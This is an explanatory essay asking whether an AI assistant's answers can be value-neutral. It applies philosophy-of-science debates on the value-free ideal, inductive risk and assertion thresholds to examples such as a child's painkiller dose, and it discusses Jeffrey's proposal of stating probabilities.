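# Is any AI assistant's answer value-neutral, and what depends on it

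## What it would mean for an answer to be value-neutral

An AI assistant is a computer program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers requests written in ordinary language. A value is a consideration about what is good, important or acceptable that can count for or against a choice. It is natural to think that no values enter the answers to requests like "What's the capital of France?", "What are the symptoms of diabetes?" or "Debug this function" with faulty code attached. Paris is the capital of France regardless of anyone's values. On this view, an assistant's values show only when someone asks for advice or an opinion, for instance about whether to change careers.

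*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of the values its model Claude expresses, relies on this assumption. The researchers had a language model sort 700,000 conversations by how much subjective judgment each called for. They dropped the more objective ones, 56% of the total, because they expected value judgments there to be absent or very unlikely to show in any meaningful way. Their sorting instructions list all three requests as examples of what to drop. The capital of France counts as purely objective, meaning the "same answer would be valid for any user". Diabetes symptoms and debugging count as mostly objective, because the knowledge is established but there is more than one valid way to convey it or to fix the code.

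There are several reasons to assume that some answers contain no values. Anyone can look up a capital city or run a repaired function to see whether it works. Disputes about values seem different, since no observation settles them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Scientific Objectivity* gives this as one reason people have wanted to keep values out of science. Some people also expect computers to be free of values. Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 40% of people thought that algorithms could make decisions without the biases of human decision-makers. Johnson rejects the crudest form of this idea, that algorithms are just mathematics and data are just facts, because the data record the habits of the society that produced them. The assumption is also convenient. If some answers contain no values, nobody can accuse the company of pushing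 its own values in them, and a tester looking for bad values can skip them.

Whether the assumption is right depends partly on how an assistant comes to answer as it does. An assistant is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. At that stage, the model might follow a question about diabetes with more exam questions instead of an answer. A further round of training, called post-training, teaches the model to answer. Developers train it on example conversations, and they have people or other models score its answers so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Somebody has to decide what earns a high score, and the companies publish long documents about this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which covers the models behind ChatGPT, contains fixed rules along with defaults that users or outside developers can override.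 Anthropic uses a "constitution" for Claude to help produce training material for later models, according to its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*. So post-training, as well as medicine, affects how long the diabetes answer is and whether it ends with advice to see a doctor.

### Epistemic values and the value-free ideal

Philosophers of science have argued for decades over a closely related assumption, and their distinction between epistemic and non-epistemic values applies here too. Epistemic values, such as accuracy and consistency with the evidence, are tied to getting at the truth. Non-epistemic values, such as safety, fairness and cost, are moral, political, social or practical. Epistemic values also call for judgment. Someone fitting a curve to data may have to choose between a simple curve and a complicated one that runs closer to the points, and the data alone don't determine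 which to choose. According to *Scientific Objectivity*, most philosophers regard this sort of value judgment as harmless because they take simplicity and accuracy to be signs that a theory is true. An answer about diabetes should reflect a concern for accuracy, so whether it is value-neutral in the disputed sense depends on whether non-epistemic values influence it.

The line between epistemic and non-epistemic values is not sharp. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, retells Johnson's example of a sleeping drug that regulators approved after trials that ignored the differences between male and female metabolism. Women ended up taking doses that were too high. Treating the male body as the standard case looked like simplicity, an epistemic value, but in Johnson's view it also brought in existing male privilege. Douglas, in *Values in Science*, reviews several such arguments and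 concludes that values can still differ in purpose and emphasis even without a clean boundary between them. That distinction is enough here. An assistant that lists thirst as a symptom of diabetes because diabetes causes thirst has an epistemic reason, while one that leaves out a frightening complication to spare the reader distress has a non-epistemic reason.

The value-free ideal is the view that non-epistemic values should play no part in deciding which claims the evidence supports. Its best-known forerunner is the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904), he held that an empirical science can tell people what they can do and what they would have to give up to do it, but never what they should do. He also held that a correct proof must convince people of any culture, whatever their ideals. In *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology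 and Economics* (1917), he asked investigators and teachers to keep establishing facts strictly separate from evaluating them. Critics objected that choosing a subject already involves an evaluation. Weber thought this missed the point, since he had never denied it. He conceded that a lecturer can push a preference with special force by "letting the facts speak for themselves", which he called the most abhorrent abuse of the lecture platform. An AI assistant could likewise push a preference while saying only true things.

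Douglas treats Weber only as a precursor. In her history, the full ideal emerged from a dispute in the 1950s. C. West Churchman and Richard Rudner had argued that scientists need ethical values to decide how much evidence is enough, because accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one both have bad consequences (philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk). Isaac Levi replied that scientists should ignore such consequences when they assess a claim and follow shared "canons of inference" such as simplicity and explanatory power. In 1977 Thomas Kuhn listed similar criteria (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness) and called them values. Because the ideal allows these values, Douglas thinks "value-free" is a somewhat inaccurate name for it.

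From the start, both sides accepted that the ideal had limits. Non-epistemic values may influence the choice of research question. As the philosopher Zina Ward observes in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, funders rightly spend more on diseases that affect humans than on diseases that affect koalas. Such values may also guide how people use the results, and they may rule out an experiment that would harm its subjects. But they may not be used to decide what the evidence shows. *Scientific Objectivity* separates this ideal from the claim that scientists can live up to it, which someone might deny while still wanting them to try. In *For Values in Science*, Brown describes a near consensus among specialists that the ideal itself is untenable, though he adds that new defences appear regularly. That consensus concerns science as a whole, where the evidence usually falls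 short of proof, so it does not imply that a simple factual answer such as "Paris" is value-laden.

In a conversation the user chooses the question, so the values behind that choice are mostly the user's. Applied to the reply, the value-free ideal would require each claim to rest only on evidence and epistemic values. Elliott points out in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* that many important influences of values on science lie outside the core of scientific reasoning, for example in how people select and frame the information that studies produce. An assistant could satisfy the ideal in every sentence about diabetes and still choose which symptoms to mention, or their order, on non-epistemic grounds.

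The debugging request fits the ideal less well, because the user wants something done. Weber held that once people agree on an end, finding the means is a factual matter. But he also warned that people who seem to agree on an end often turn out, when they discuss the means, to have understood it differently. A programmer who asks for a function that works may mean one that passes the tests, one that an attacker cannot exploit, or one that colleagues will be able to read next year. A fix that serves one of these ends can fail another, and the request does not always make clear which the user meant.

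### Five senses of "value-laden"

Two people can disagree about whether an answer is value-laden because they mean different things by the word. Ward (2021), in *On "Value-Laden" Science*, distinguished four ways in which a value can bear on a choice. The values concerned are non-epistemic ones, and the short labels here are for convenience:

- **Motive.** A value moves someone to make the choice.
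- **Justification.** A value is a good reason for the choice, whether or not anyone acted on that reason.
- **Cause.** Someone's holding a value influences the choice, even if the person choosing neither shares that value nor knows of it.
- **Effect.** The choice promotes or damages something of value in the world.

A person's motive for a choice can easily differ from what justifies it. In one of Ward's examples, Peter becomes a vegetarian to fit in with his vegetarian friends. The suffering of animals also justifies his choice, but it did not motivate him. A choice can also have a cause that was not the chooser's motive. In another example, Keira wants to save money, so she lists the ten cheapest dogs at the animal shelter, and her son Randall picks the cutest of them. Keira's frugality helped cause Randall's choice, though he was not thinking about money.

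All four senses concern choices. Ward does not claim that her list is complete, and a fifth sense, **content**, concerns wording. A sentence can itself contain an evaluation, as sentences with "cruel" or "reckless" do (philosophers call such words thick concepts). In *Fact and Value* (2007), John Dupré makes a related separation between the products of science and its inputs when he examines the view that science deals only in facts. One can likewise ask whether a finished sentence is purely factual without asking what led someone to write it.

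Suppose an assistant replies that the common symptoms of diabetes are thirst, frequent urination, tiredness, blurred vision and unexplained weight loss, and that anyone who has them should see a doctor. The content of the symptom list is close to plain description, but the word "should" makes the advice to see a doctor a recommendation.

Dividing the reply by what justifies each part gives nearly the same split. Medical evidence justifies the claim that diabetes causes thirst. The reader's health, a non-epistemic value, justifies adding the advice and would also justify putting the most urgent warning signs first. Stopping at five symptoms is harder to classify. It saves the reader time but makes the list less complete, so even the descriptive half of the reply involves a choice that evidence about diabetes does not settle.

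Motive is the awkward sense to apply to a language model, because it requires someone who has motives. If a doctor had written the reply, one could ask whether she was thinking of the patient or of a lawsuit. It is unclear what would count as an answer to that question about a model. Sterkenburg sets aside the choices of a machine-learning algorithm itself ("whatever that might mean") and looks at the choices of the engineers who designed it. One can ask about the engineers' motives, but the reply would not reveal them. It would be the same whether they trained the model to recommend doctors out of concern for patients or for their company's legal position. Sterkenburg also notes that Eric Winsberg criticises Ward's scheme, rejecting psychological accounts of values in favour of a logical one drawn from decision theory. His objection has some force for a language model, because it is easier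 to say what would justify an answer than what, if anything, moved the model to give it.

The causal sense applies without this difficulty. People funded research on diabetes because they cared about health. A company trained the assistant because it wanted customers, and someone there decided that medical questions deserved attention. The sense of effect applies just as easily, since the reply may lead a reader to go to a clinic or lie awake.

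These two senses apply to nearly everything. Ward regards them as uninteresting for choices where an error would have practical consequences. In Sterkenburg's summary, her reasons are that every part of science results from somebody's decision to pursue it, and that saying a choice with practical consequences affects goods in the world is close to a tautology. He finds the same in machine learning. Both senses also apply when an assistant answers "Paris" to a question about the capital of France. The same company trained the assistant for the same commercial reasons, and the person who reads the answer may book the right train because of it. If that were enough to make an answer value-laden, "Paris" would be as value-laden as an answer about changing careers, and the two senses would not help a tester decide where to look for values.

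Particular causal claims can be investigated and might be false, such as the claim that a company's fear of lawsuits made its model recommend doctors more often. The philosopher Helen Longino has urged people to stop asking whether social values play a role in science and to ask instead which values, whose, and how. Asking the same questions about assistants makes the causal sense of neutrality useful again. Effects also differ greatly in size, and an answer can be neutral in its aim while its effects favour one group over another. But saying only that values had some influence on an answer, or that the answer has some influence on the world, does not distinguish one request from another. Requests can be distinguished by the justification and content of their answers, and also by motive when there is a person whose motives can be examined.

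### One answer and the policy behind it

Developers hardly ever choose a single reply like the one examined so far. Post-training shapes a response policy, a model's general disposition to answer in certain ways across many prompts, and each reply is an instance of that policy. The policy behind the diabetes reply might be to list the common symptoms of an illness and then recommend seeing a doctor.

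A policy can have faults that none of its instances has. The Integrity Institute's *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology* reports a worry from Anthropic's constitution that training Claude always to recommend professional help might lead the model to see itself as an entity that cares more about bureaucratic box-ticking than about helping people. Someone who checked whether each reply was sensible on its own could miss this fault, because no single recommendation to see a doctor has it.

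Does an answer inherit the values behind its policy? Ward discusses a similar question about science. Some philosophers say that when the evidence leaves several options open, scientists must use non-epistemic values to choose among them. Others reply that the scientist could toss a coin. P. D. Magnus responds that if he tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants for lunch, his values do not determine how it lands, but they did lead him to toss it, because he did not want to spend more time choosing. His values are therefore still among the causes of where he eats. It is less clear whether the choice of restaurant also depends on them for its justification. Ward grants for the sake of argument that only a non-epistemic value could justify tossing the coin, but she finds that it takes a further argument to show that only such a value could justify the option the coin picks.

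This matters in practice for language models because they usually pick their words partly by chance. An assistant that could repair a function in three equally good ways may offer a different one each time someone asks. It would be odd to look for a value that justified offering one repair over another. But the developer's decision to let the model offer one repair, instead of laying out all three with their drawbacks, does need a justification, which is probably that it saves the user's time. So the claim that an answer is value-laden in the sense of justification may be true of the policy but false of the particular answer, and anyone who makes the claim needs to specify which they mean.

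The definition also needs to specify whose choice it is about. Sterkenburg's proposal to look only at the engineers suits a program that recognises handwritten digits, but it suits an assistant less well because an assistant's developers deliberately leave things open. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly describes the factors and priorities that the company wants Claude to weigh in reaching "holistic judgments about what to do", which it presents as preparation for situations that rules would fail to anticipate. The Integrity Institute questions whether "judgment" is the right word for what the model does. Either way, Anthropic's staff did not decide in advance that blurred vision would come fourth in a list of symptoms.

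Users also choose some of what goes into an answer. Someone can ask for the early signs of diabetes in children, or for a list with no advice attached, and OpenAI's overridable defaults exist for such cases. How much this matters depends on which values neutrality is supposed to exclude, and Elliott describes a disagreement among philosophers about that. Douglas's formulation of the value-free ideal excludes all social and ethical values from scientific reasoning. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann read the ideal as excluding only the scientist's personal values, so a scientist who used the values of the people affected to settle a doubtful point would not violate it. If their reading is applied to assistants, a reply about diabetes is neutral when its emphasis comes from what the user cares about, but not when the same emphasis comes from what the developer cares about. On Douglas's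 formulation, the source of the emphasis makes no difference.

A developer that leaves every such choice to the user is still making a value judgment. OpenAI goes some way towards this approach. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI does not train its models to decide which instructions to obey by judging what is good for society, because doing so would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a non-epistemic reason, since it concerns who ought to hold a certain kind of power. A model trained this way may give many answers in which OpenAI's opinions play no part, but the policy of deferring to instructions still rests on a view about what is acceptable for a company to do.

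## How the cost of error enters the decision to assert

Suppose a parent asks an assistant how much of a painkiller to give a four-year-old, and the assistant answers questions of this kind correctly four times out of five. Medical evidence alone cannot settle whether that is good enough for it to state a number, because the question is how much evidence is enough. Rudner and Levi disagreed about the same question for scientists. Rudner defended the argument from inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a claim on evidence that does not settle it. This is perhaps the most common argument against the value-free ideal, according to Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*.

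### Rudner's argument

Rudner began *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) by setting aside the usual reasons for thinking that scientists make value judgments, such as that they choose which problems to study and that their likes and dislikes affect their work. He agreed with defenders of value-free science that these reasons were too weak. He wanted to find a value judgment inside the scientist's own work, and his argument runs as follows:

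1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

Rudner supported the fourth step with two cases from factory quality control. People would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but they would settle for less certainty before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also thought it would be instructive to know how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before setting off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He wondered whether they had thought about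 the problem in this form at all.

Rudner claimed that any adequate account of scientific method has to include such a value judgment, whether or not scientists notice themselves making it. He left the study of what scientists actually think to psychology and sociology. He still valued objectivity, and thought scientists would be more objective if they were precise about their value judgments than if they made them by unexamined intuition.

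Rudner acknowledged that others, including Churchman, had made the point before him in some form. Sterkenburg traces the argument to Churchman's *Theory of Experimental Inference* (1948). The term "inductive risk" comes from Carl Hempel, as Henschen notes in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk?* (2021).

Douglas gave the argument its modern form in 2000, using research on whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer. Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025) describe the example in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* but reject the argument. Toxicologists compare cancer rates in exposed and unexposed animals, and must decide how large a difference to count as a real effect. If they set the threshold low, they risk a false alarm, and industry may pay for needless regulation, but if they set it high, they risk missing a real danger to public health. Douglas argues that they should weigh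 these consequences when they set the threshold.

She also extended the argument to choices scientists make before reaching a conclusion, such as how to collect, analyse and interpret data. Some toxicologists think dioxin is harmless below a certain dose, while others think the risk rises steadily from zero. A strict standard for what counts as an effect tends to discard the small differences seen at low doses, which makes the data seem to support the first view. Hicks and colleagues add the choice of definitions and the decision about when to stop. An assistant repairing a function, for example, has to decide when to stop testing and report that the bug is gone. How many tests it should run depends partly on whether the function sorts holiday photographs or controls a hospital pump.

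### Deriving the threshold

A little arithmetic makes Rudner's fourth step exact. Suppose a speaker thinks that a claim has probability p of being true. Stating it flatly brings a benefit b if it is true and costs c if it is false, and saying nothing is worth zero. On average, then, stating the claim is worth pb − (1 − p)c. This is more than zero when pb is greater than (1 − p)c, and solving for p gives:

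p > c/(b + c)

The fraction on the right is the assertion threshold, the probability of being right above which the speaker should state the claim flatly.

In a pub quiz, a wrong answer may be about as bad as a right one is good, so we can set b = 1 and c = 1, which gives a threshold of 0.5. For the painkiller, suppose that b is still 1 but c is 19, because a wrong answer could harm the child. The threshold is then 19/20, or 0.95. A speaker who is 80% sure of each answer should state the quiz answer, because doing so is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, but not the dose, because stating it is worth 0.8 − 3.8 = −3. A speaker who was 99% sure would state both, and one who was 40% sure would state neither, so the difference in harm changes the decision only when the probability lies between 0.5 and 0.95.

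The value-free ideal is meant to ensure that p depends only on the evidence. A parent's hope that a large dose is safe doesn't make it more likely to be safe. Here c is a non-epistemic value because it measures harm to a child, and b is partly one because a right answer relieves the child's pain. Douglas distinguishes a direct role for values, in which someone believes a claim because it would be good if it were true, from an indirect role, in which values help decide how much evidence is enough. She rejects the direct role and thinks the indirect one is unavoidable. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, points out that the two roles involve different values. It would be bad for Magnus to have cancer, but if he does have it, it would be good for him to believe that he does. The formula should include only the second kind of value, which is the value of believing a claim given whether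 it is true.

Magnus counts four such values, because believing a claim and not believing it can each turn out well or badly. The formula needs only two because it treats silence as worth zero whether the claim is true or false. That assumption is sometimes wrong. Suppose that if the assistant withholds the right dose, the child goes untreated all night, which counts as a loss of 4. Speaking is then better than silence by 5 when the answer is right, so b becomes 5 and the threshold falls to 19/24, or about 0.79. The speaker who is 80% sure is now just above the threshold and should state the dose.

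In the quiz, b and c might measure only the value of a true belief and the badness of a false one, both of which are epistemic. But Magnus, following William James, holds that the aims of believing truths and avoiding errors conflict, and that epistemology cannot determine how to weigh one against the other. Even setting b = c is a choice about how to weigh them. It is less clear whether this choice has to be non-epistemic, and Levi's defence of the value-free ideal depends on its being epistemic.

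Hicks and colleagues warn against taking such calculations too literally. The speaker's estimate of p can be wrong, and the calculation puts very different outcomes on a single scale. Setting c at 19 assumes that harming a child is exactly nineteen times as bad as helping one is good, and nobody knows how to measure that. The numbers here illustrate how the decision depends on costs and are not estimates of those costs.

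### Defending the value-free ideal

Levi objected that Rudner's argument has a hidden premise, which Uygun Tunc and Tunc report as the claim that to accept a hypothesis as true is to choose to act on it in pursuit of a particular objective. If accepting and acting are different, a chemist can accept that a drug is safe while the manufacturer waits for more evidence before selling it. In practice, engineers routinely use Newton's mechanics while knowing that it is strictly false, and governments sometimes act on weak evidence without causing any scientist to believe the claim. For Levi, whether to accept a claim should depend on the aims of inquiry, such as finding true and informative answers. His scientist still needs a threshold, but b and c measure only how far a belief advances or sets back those aims, so the drug and the belt buckles could have the same threshold.

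This is a serious objection, and Henschen argues that neither Douglas nor the philosopher Torsten Wilholt has refuted it. But it concerns what someone accepts, whereas the parent receives an assertion. A pharmacist might properly believe, with 80% confidence, that the right dose is five millilitres. Telling a parent so is a further act, and the pharmacist can foresee what the parent will do with the number. According to Johnson, Douglas similarly argues that scientists have a duty not to make statements recklessly or negligently, because people treat those statements as expert testimony.

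Uygun Tunc and Tunc reply that publishing a result is a speech act, which obliges researchers to be honest, disclose their methods and claim no more than the research supports. They leave weighing the consequences to whoever acts on the result. This seems reasonable for a journal article, because readers can examine the methods and officials with their own advisers consider the policy implications. It suits the parent much less well. The parent asked because they could not judge the matter themselves, and nobody else will check the answer before they give the dose. So Levi may be right about scientific belief, but that would not give an assistant any reason to ignore the harm a wrong dose could do.

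Another defence is to fix the threshold by convention. In many fields, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Wilholt argued in 2009 that such conventions help researchers trust one another's results, since they need not find out how each colleague weighs the possible errors. Stephen John argues that scientists should also keep to a fixed, high standard when they address the public, because they cannot fit the standard to each person's interests. Uygun Tunc and Tunc add that psychologists and economists apply the same 5% level to hypotheses that would please feminists and to hypotheses that would please conservatives, which is hard to explain if researchers' social values determine the level. They also say that a shared level makes findings comparable, and that even a researcher working alone would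 need a fixed level to compare this year's experiment with last year's.

A convention stops individuals from adjusting the standard to suit themselves, but values may still have gone into it. Magnus gives the example of a student who applies the 5% rule without understanding it. The rule doesn't express the student's values, but statisticians understand what it trades off, and some community settled on it, perhaps long ago. Per Wikman-Svahn uses the term "value inertia" for the way a practice carries past values into the present. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook of his day as saying that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

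The formula shows what values a threshold implies. An assistant that states claims only above 0.95, whatever the subject, behaves as if every error were nineteen times as bad as a right answer is good. It withholds quiz answers of which it is 80% sure and loses an expected 0.6 each time. Where an error is 99 times as bad as a right answer is good, it speaks too readily, because the threshold should be 0.99. Trust and comparability, which for an assistant are largely practical benefits, may justify those losses, but someone has to judge that they do.

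The most recent defence directly challenges the use of social values to set evidential thresholds. Douglas had argued that any threshold is arbitrary without such values. In *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* (2025), Uygun Tunc and Tunc reply that social values have the same problem and add epistemic costs. Their earlier draft imagines researchers with feminist values who are testing whether a drug causes breast cancer, and who relax the significance level from 5% to 9% to miss fewer real dangers. Feminist values give no reason to count a result at 8.99% but not one at 9.01%. They think the problem is ordinary vagueness, as with heaps of sand, which exist even though no particular grain turns a collection into a heap. They conclude that a field needs only an approximate threshold, which researchers can set by asking which threshold makes their methods most reliable in the long run.

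Social values cannot fix an exact threshold, but this is an equally weak objection to both sides. If the cost of a wrong dose is between 15 and 25, the threshold is between about 0.94 and 0.96, which is precise enough to distinguish the dose question from the quiz question.

It is hard to see how reliability alone could set the threshold. The probability that a positive finding is right depends on the significance level, but also on how many of the hypotheses under test are true and how good the studies are at detecting them. If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, tests at the 5% level produce 45 false alarms from the 900 false ones. If the studies detect 80 of the true ones, 64% of the 125 positive findings are right. At the 0.5% level, studies of the same size detect only about 50 of the true hypotheses but produce only four or five false alarms, so about 92% of the positive findings are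 right. The stricter level avoids about 40 false alarms but misses about 30 more true hypotheses.

Uygun Tunc and Tunc say that scientists look for the best balance between discovery and accuracy, and that both aims are internal to science. They also explain differences between fields by factors such as sample sizes and the share of hypotheses that are true. These factors affect which tradeoffs between false alarms and missed discoveries are possible, but to choose among them, someone still has to decide how many missed discoveries one false alarm is worth. If the discoveries are carcinogens, it would be strange to decide that without considering the people who would get cancer.

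Their long-run view also suits science better than it suits an assistant. They present value-freedom as an ideal for a whole community that controls its errors over time. A later study can correct a false finding, but the parent will give the dose tonight, before anyone is likely to correct the assistant's answer.

Uygun Tunc and Tunc raise another, stronger objection. If social values may move a threshold, it is unclear what stops them from moving it anywhere. People could set it low enough to "confirm" almost anything. Psychologists once showed, for example, that loose statistical practice could produce evidence that listening to a Beatles song makes people younger. People could also set the threshold high enough to dismiss any evidence they dislike. Uygun Tunc and Tunc argue that a limit based on epistemic standards would bring back the value-free ideal, while having no limit would let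 values decide the conclusion. The formula doesn't solve this problem, because although it keeps values out of p, a company could still keep its assistant from ever mentioning an awkward fact by setting c at ten thousand.

Hoyningen-Huene's *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk* argues that value judgments about inductive risk do not threaten the objectivity of science, because they do not lower the thresholds of evidence that objectivity requires. If the same limit applied to an assistant, high stakes could raise the evidence needed for an assertion above some minimum but never lower it below that minimum. This would rule out reckless assertion but still allow excessive silence, and it would sometimes forbid an uncertain answer to someone for whom any answer is better than none.

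### Machine learning

Johnson extends the argument from scientists to machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions. She argues that even a superhuman engineer with no selfish interests could not make such a program value-free. Part of her case is inductive risk. The engineer cannot just aim for accuracy, because how accurate the program needs to be depends on what happens when it is wrong. For a program that recognises human shapes, 70% accuracy is a nuisance but acceptable if it switches on the lights in an office, while it should be close to perfect if it steers a car away from pedestrians. Johnson adds that machine learning programs are fast and widespread, so their errors will probably reach further than those of any individual scientist.

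Johnson's main example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined more than seven thousand of its scores and found that it mislabelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Later work showed that three plausible measures of fairness cannot in general all be satisfied at once: equal accuracy across groups, equal rates of false alarms, and equal rates of missed reoffenders. More data would not settle which errors matter most. Johnson reads the demand for equal false alarms as an argument from inductive risk, since it rests on the harm done to people wrongly labelled dangerous. Defenders of such programs also argue from risk, because they think judges working without them would be more biased.

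Johnson also argues that epistemic values cannot be separated from other values. Data are always consistent with more than one conclusion, so anyone who generalises from them needs further assumptions or preferences. Drawing on Longino's work, Johnson raises two objections to the idea that these can be purely epistemic. The first is that people may justify their preferences partly on political grounds. Scientists usually want a new theory to agree with accepted ones, but a feminist who thinks that accepted theories have helped to keep women down has a reason to prefer novelty. The second, which underlies her example of the sleeping drug, is that an epistemic value such as simplicity can take on social content from the world in which people apply it. Johnson thinks that engineers face the same problem when they choose between a simple model and a flexible one.

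Sterkenburg replied in December 2025 that parts of this argument are hasty, because the assumptions that connect data to a conclusion need not be general values. Someone who examines one sample of a salt may conclude that every sample forms the same kind of crystal, because they believe that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form. That is a belief about crystals, and the motive for relying on it is epistemic. One could still ask what ultimately justifies generalising from the past. Sterkenburg answers that if nothing does, then moral and political values don't either, since otherwise appealing to them would solve a problem that philosophers have failed to solve since Hume. He adds that theorists developed some general learning methods without a particular social setting in mind, and that an engineer can rely on the theorists' reasons.

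But he accepts Johnson's conclusion, and he reaches it by looking at how engineers build a real system. His example is a program from 1989 that read handwritten digits. Its designers, Yann LeCun and colleagues, had epistemic reasons for some of the design, such as knowing that a detector useful in one part of an image will probably be useful in another. The evidence did not force two other choices. Their training method needed a smooth measure of error, which a simple count of misread digits is not, so they used one that was mathematically convenient. They also judged that numerals from mail passing through Buffalo, New York, were representative enough.

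Sterkenburg leaves open whether mathematical convenience belongs with social and ethical values. It counts as non-epistemic if practical values do, but it is a mild case, since knowing that engineers chose an error measure for convenience would tell a tester very little about a model's morals or politics. Inductive risk leads more directly to the values people worry about. Sterkenburg does not examine it at length, but he notes that philosophers generally consider it the strongest argument of this kind. In his account, it arises when someone decides that a trained model has tested well enough to be used.

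### Answering strangers

The engineer in Johnson's example knows whether the program will control lights or a car, but the developer of an assistant does not know how each answer will be used, because a single model answers both the quiz player and the parent. The wording of a question may not reveal the stakes either. A pharmacology student, a novelist and a parent about to give a child medicine might all ask for the same dose in the same words, so the assistant's threshold for asserting an answer has to be part of a response policy that covers all of them.

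Suppose that 1,000 people ask about the dose and the assistant is 80% sure of its answer. For 900 of them the stakes are like those of a quiz, and an answer is worth 0.6 to each on average. The other 100 are about to give a child the medicine, and an answer is worth −3 to each of them on average. The total is 540 − 300 = 240, so answering seems better than silence. If 250 were about to give the medicine, the total would be 450 − 750 = −300, and silence would be better. The policy should switch from answering to silence when the share of people about to give the medicine passes one in six, even though the facts about the drug stay the same.

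Adding up gains and losses in this way is itself a moral choice. In the first case, the policy leaves 100 parents worse off on average so that 900 curious people can have their answer. Someone who thinks small benefits to many people cannot make up for serious harm to a few would keep the assistant silent even in this case. A pharmacist with one customer at the counter doesn't face this choice, and can also ask what the dose is for. An assistant can ask too, but the question delays everyone and some people will not answer truthfully.

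An assistant's errors can also affect many users at once. If a thousand pharmacists each relied on their own judgment and were each right 80% of the time, about 200 of them would give a wrong dose on a typical night. An assistant that is right 80% of the time but gives every user the same answer has a one in five chance of misleading all thousand. The average number of errors is the same, but a health service might cope with 200 poisoned children and not with a thousand. A developer who cares about the worst case therefore has a reason to set the threshold higher than the formula gives.

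Hicks and colleagues point out that the argument from inductive risk can be limited to foreseeable consequences, as Douglas does. Even under this limit, a developer may be responsible for stakes it does not know in individual cases. It can foresee that some users will face high stakes, even if it cannot tell which ones, and it may be able to estimate how many from the conversations themselves.

It is harder to say whose values should determine how much each error matters. People may differ even in how much weight they give to avoiding harm. Uygun Tunc and Tunc cite studies in which liberals gave it more weight, relative to other values, than conservatives did. It is also possible that nobody decided how much each error matters. Magnus describes software that engineers rush out to meet a deadline, so that its risks reflect neither the user's values nor the company's. A language model's readiness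 to state a dose could likewise be a side effect of training aimed at something else. No one's values would then explain the threshold, although parents would still face the consequences of a wrong dose. But once the developer has measured how often the model gives wrong doses, leaving the threshold unchanged is a decision that needs a justification.

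## Stating a probability, or declining to answer

Besides stating the dose or saying nothing, the assistant could say "I'm about 80% sure that it's five millilitres" and let the parent decide what to do. If an assistant can always do this, it may not need an assertion threshold, and its developer may not need to judge how bad a wrong answer would be.

### Jeffrey's reply to Rudner

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, proposed that scientists state the probabilities of hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them. He agreed that accepting or rejecting hypotheses would require scientists to make value judgments, but he argued that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is not their job because they cannot do it well.

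His example is a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample give some probability that the whole batch is free of active virus. A physician is deciding whether to give it to a child, and a vet is deciding whether to give it to a pet monkey. The probability might be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child. The hypothesis that the vaccine is free of active virus doesn't specify who will receive it, so a scientist who accepts or rejects it once and for all will give the wrong answer for either the physician or the vet. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because the vet then goes without vaccine that was good enough for the monkey. The problem is worse for scientific laws, because people rely on them in a great variety of decisions.

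Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give the physician and the vet the same probability and let each of them decide. In the formula for the assertion threshold, the scientist supplies p, and the person who acts supplies the benefit b and the cost c.

Stating a probability suits an assistant because it answers the student, the novelist and the parent without knowing which of them is asking. If it tells all of them "80%", it doesn't have to weigh the interests of 900 curious people against those of 100 parents, because the curious people get an answer and the parents know to check it.

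Jeffrey admitted that his view had "great difficulties". It needs a satisfactory theory of how probable a given body of evidence makes a hypothesis, and would be hard to apply even with one. It also looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws without adding a degree of confirmation. Rudner had also objected in 1953 that a scientist who determines that the probability is p has thereby accepted the hypothesis that it is p. Jeffrey replied that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others. But he counted this objection among the most serious difficulties, and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to his own view without saving Rudner's.

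Rudner's objection still applies, though the remaining risk is usually smaller. Suppose the assistant reports 96% when a more careful estimate would have been 94%. Most users would act the same either way, but a parent whose threshold is 95% would give the dose when they should have held back. Someone has to decide how carefully to estimate the probability before reporting it, and it is reasonable to take more care when a small error could hurt a child.

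### Hedging until no reasonable doubt remains

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) avoids some of Jeffrey's difficulties because it does not require scientists to give probabilities. They can report a range, compare the results of several models, or say only that something is possible. They can also make a claim conditional, as in "if you accept these error rates, the data show an effect". Betz's main point is that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as facts that people rely on without question, such as that plutonium is toxic or that Africa is larger than Australia. He thinks any remaining risk of error is then not worth weighing.

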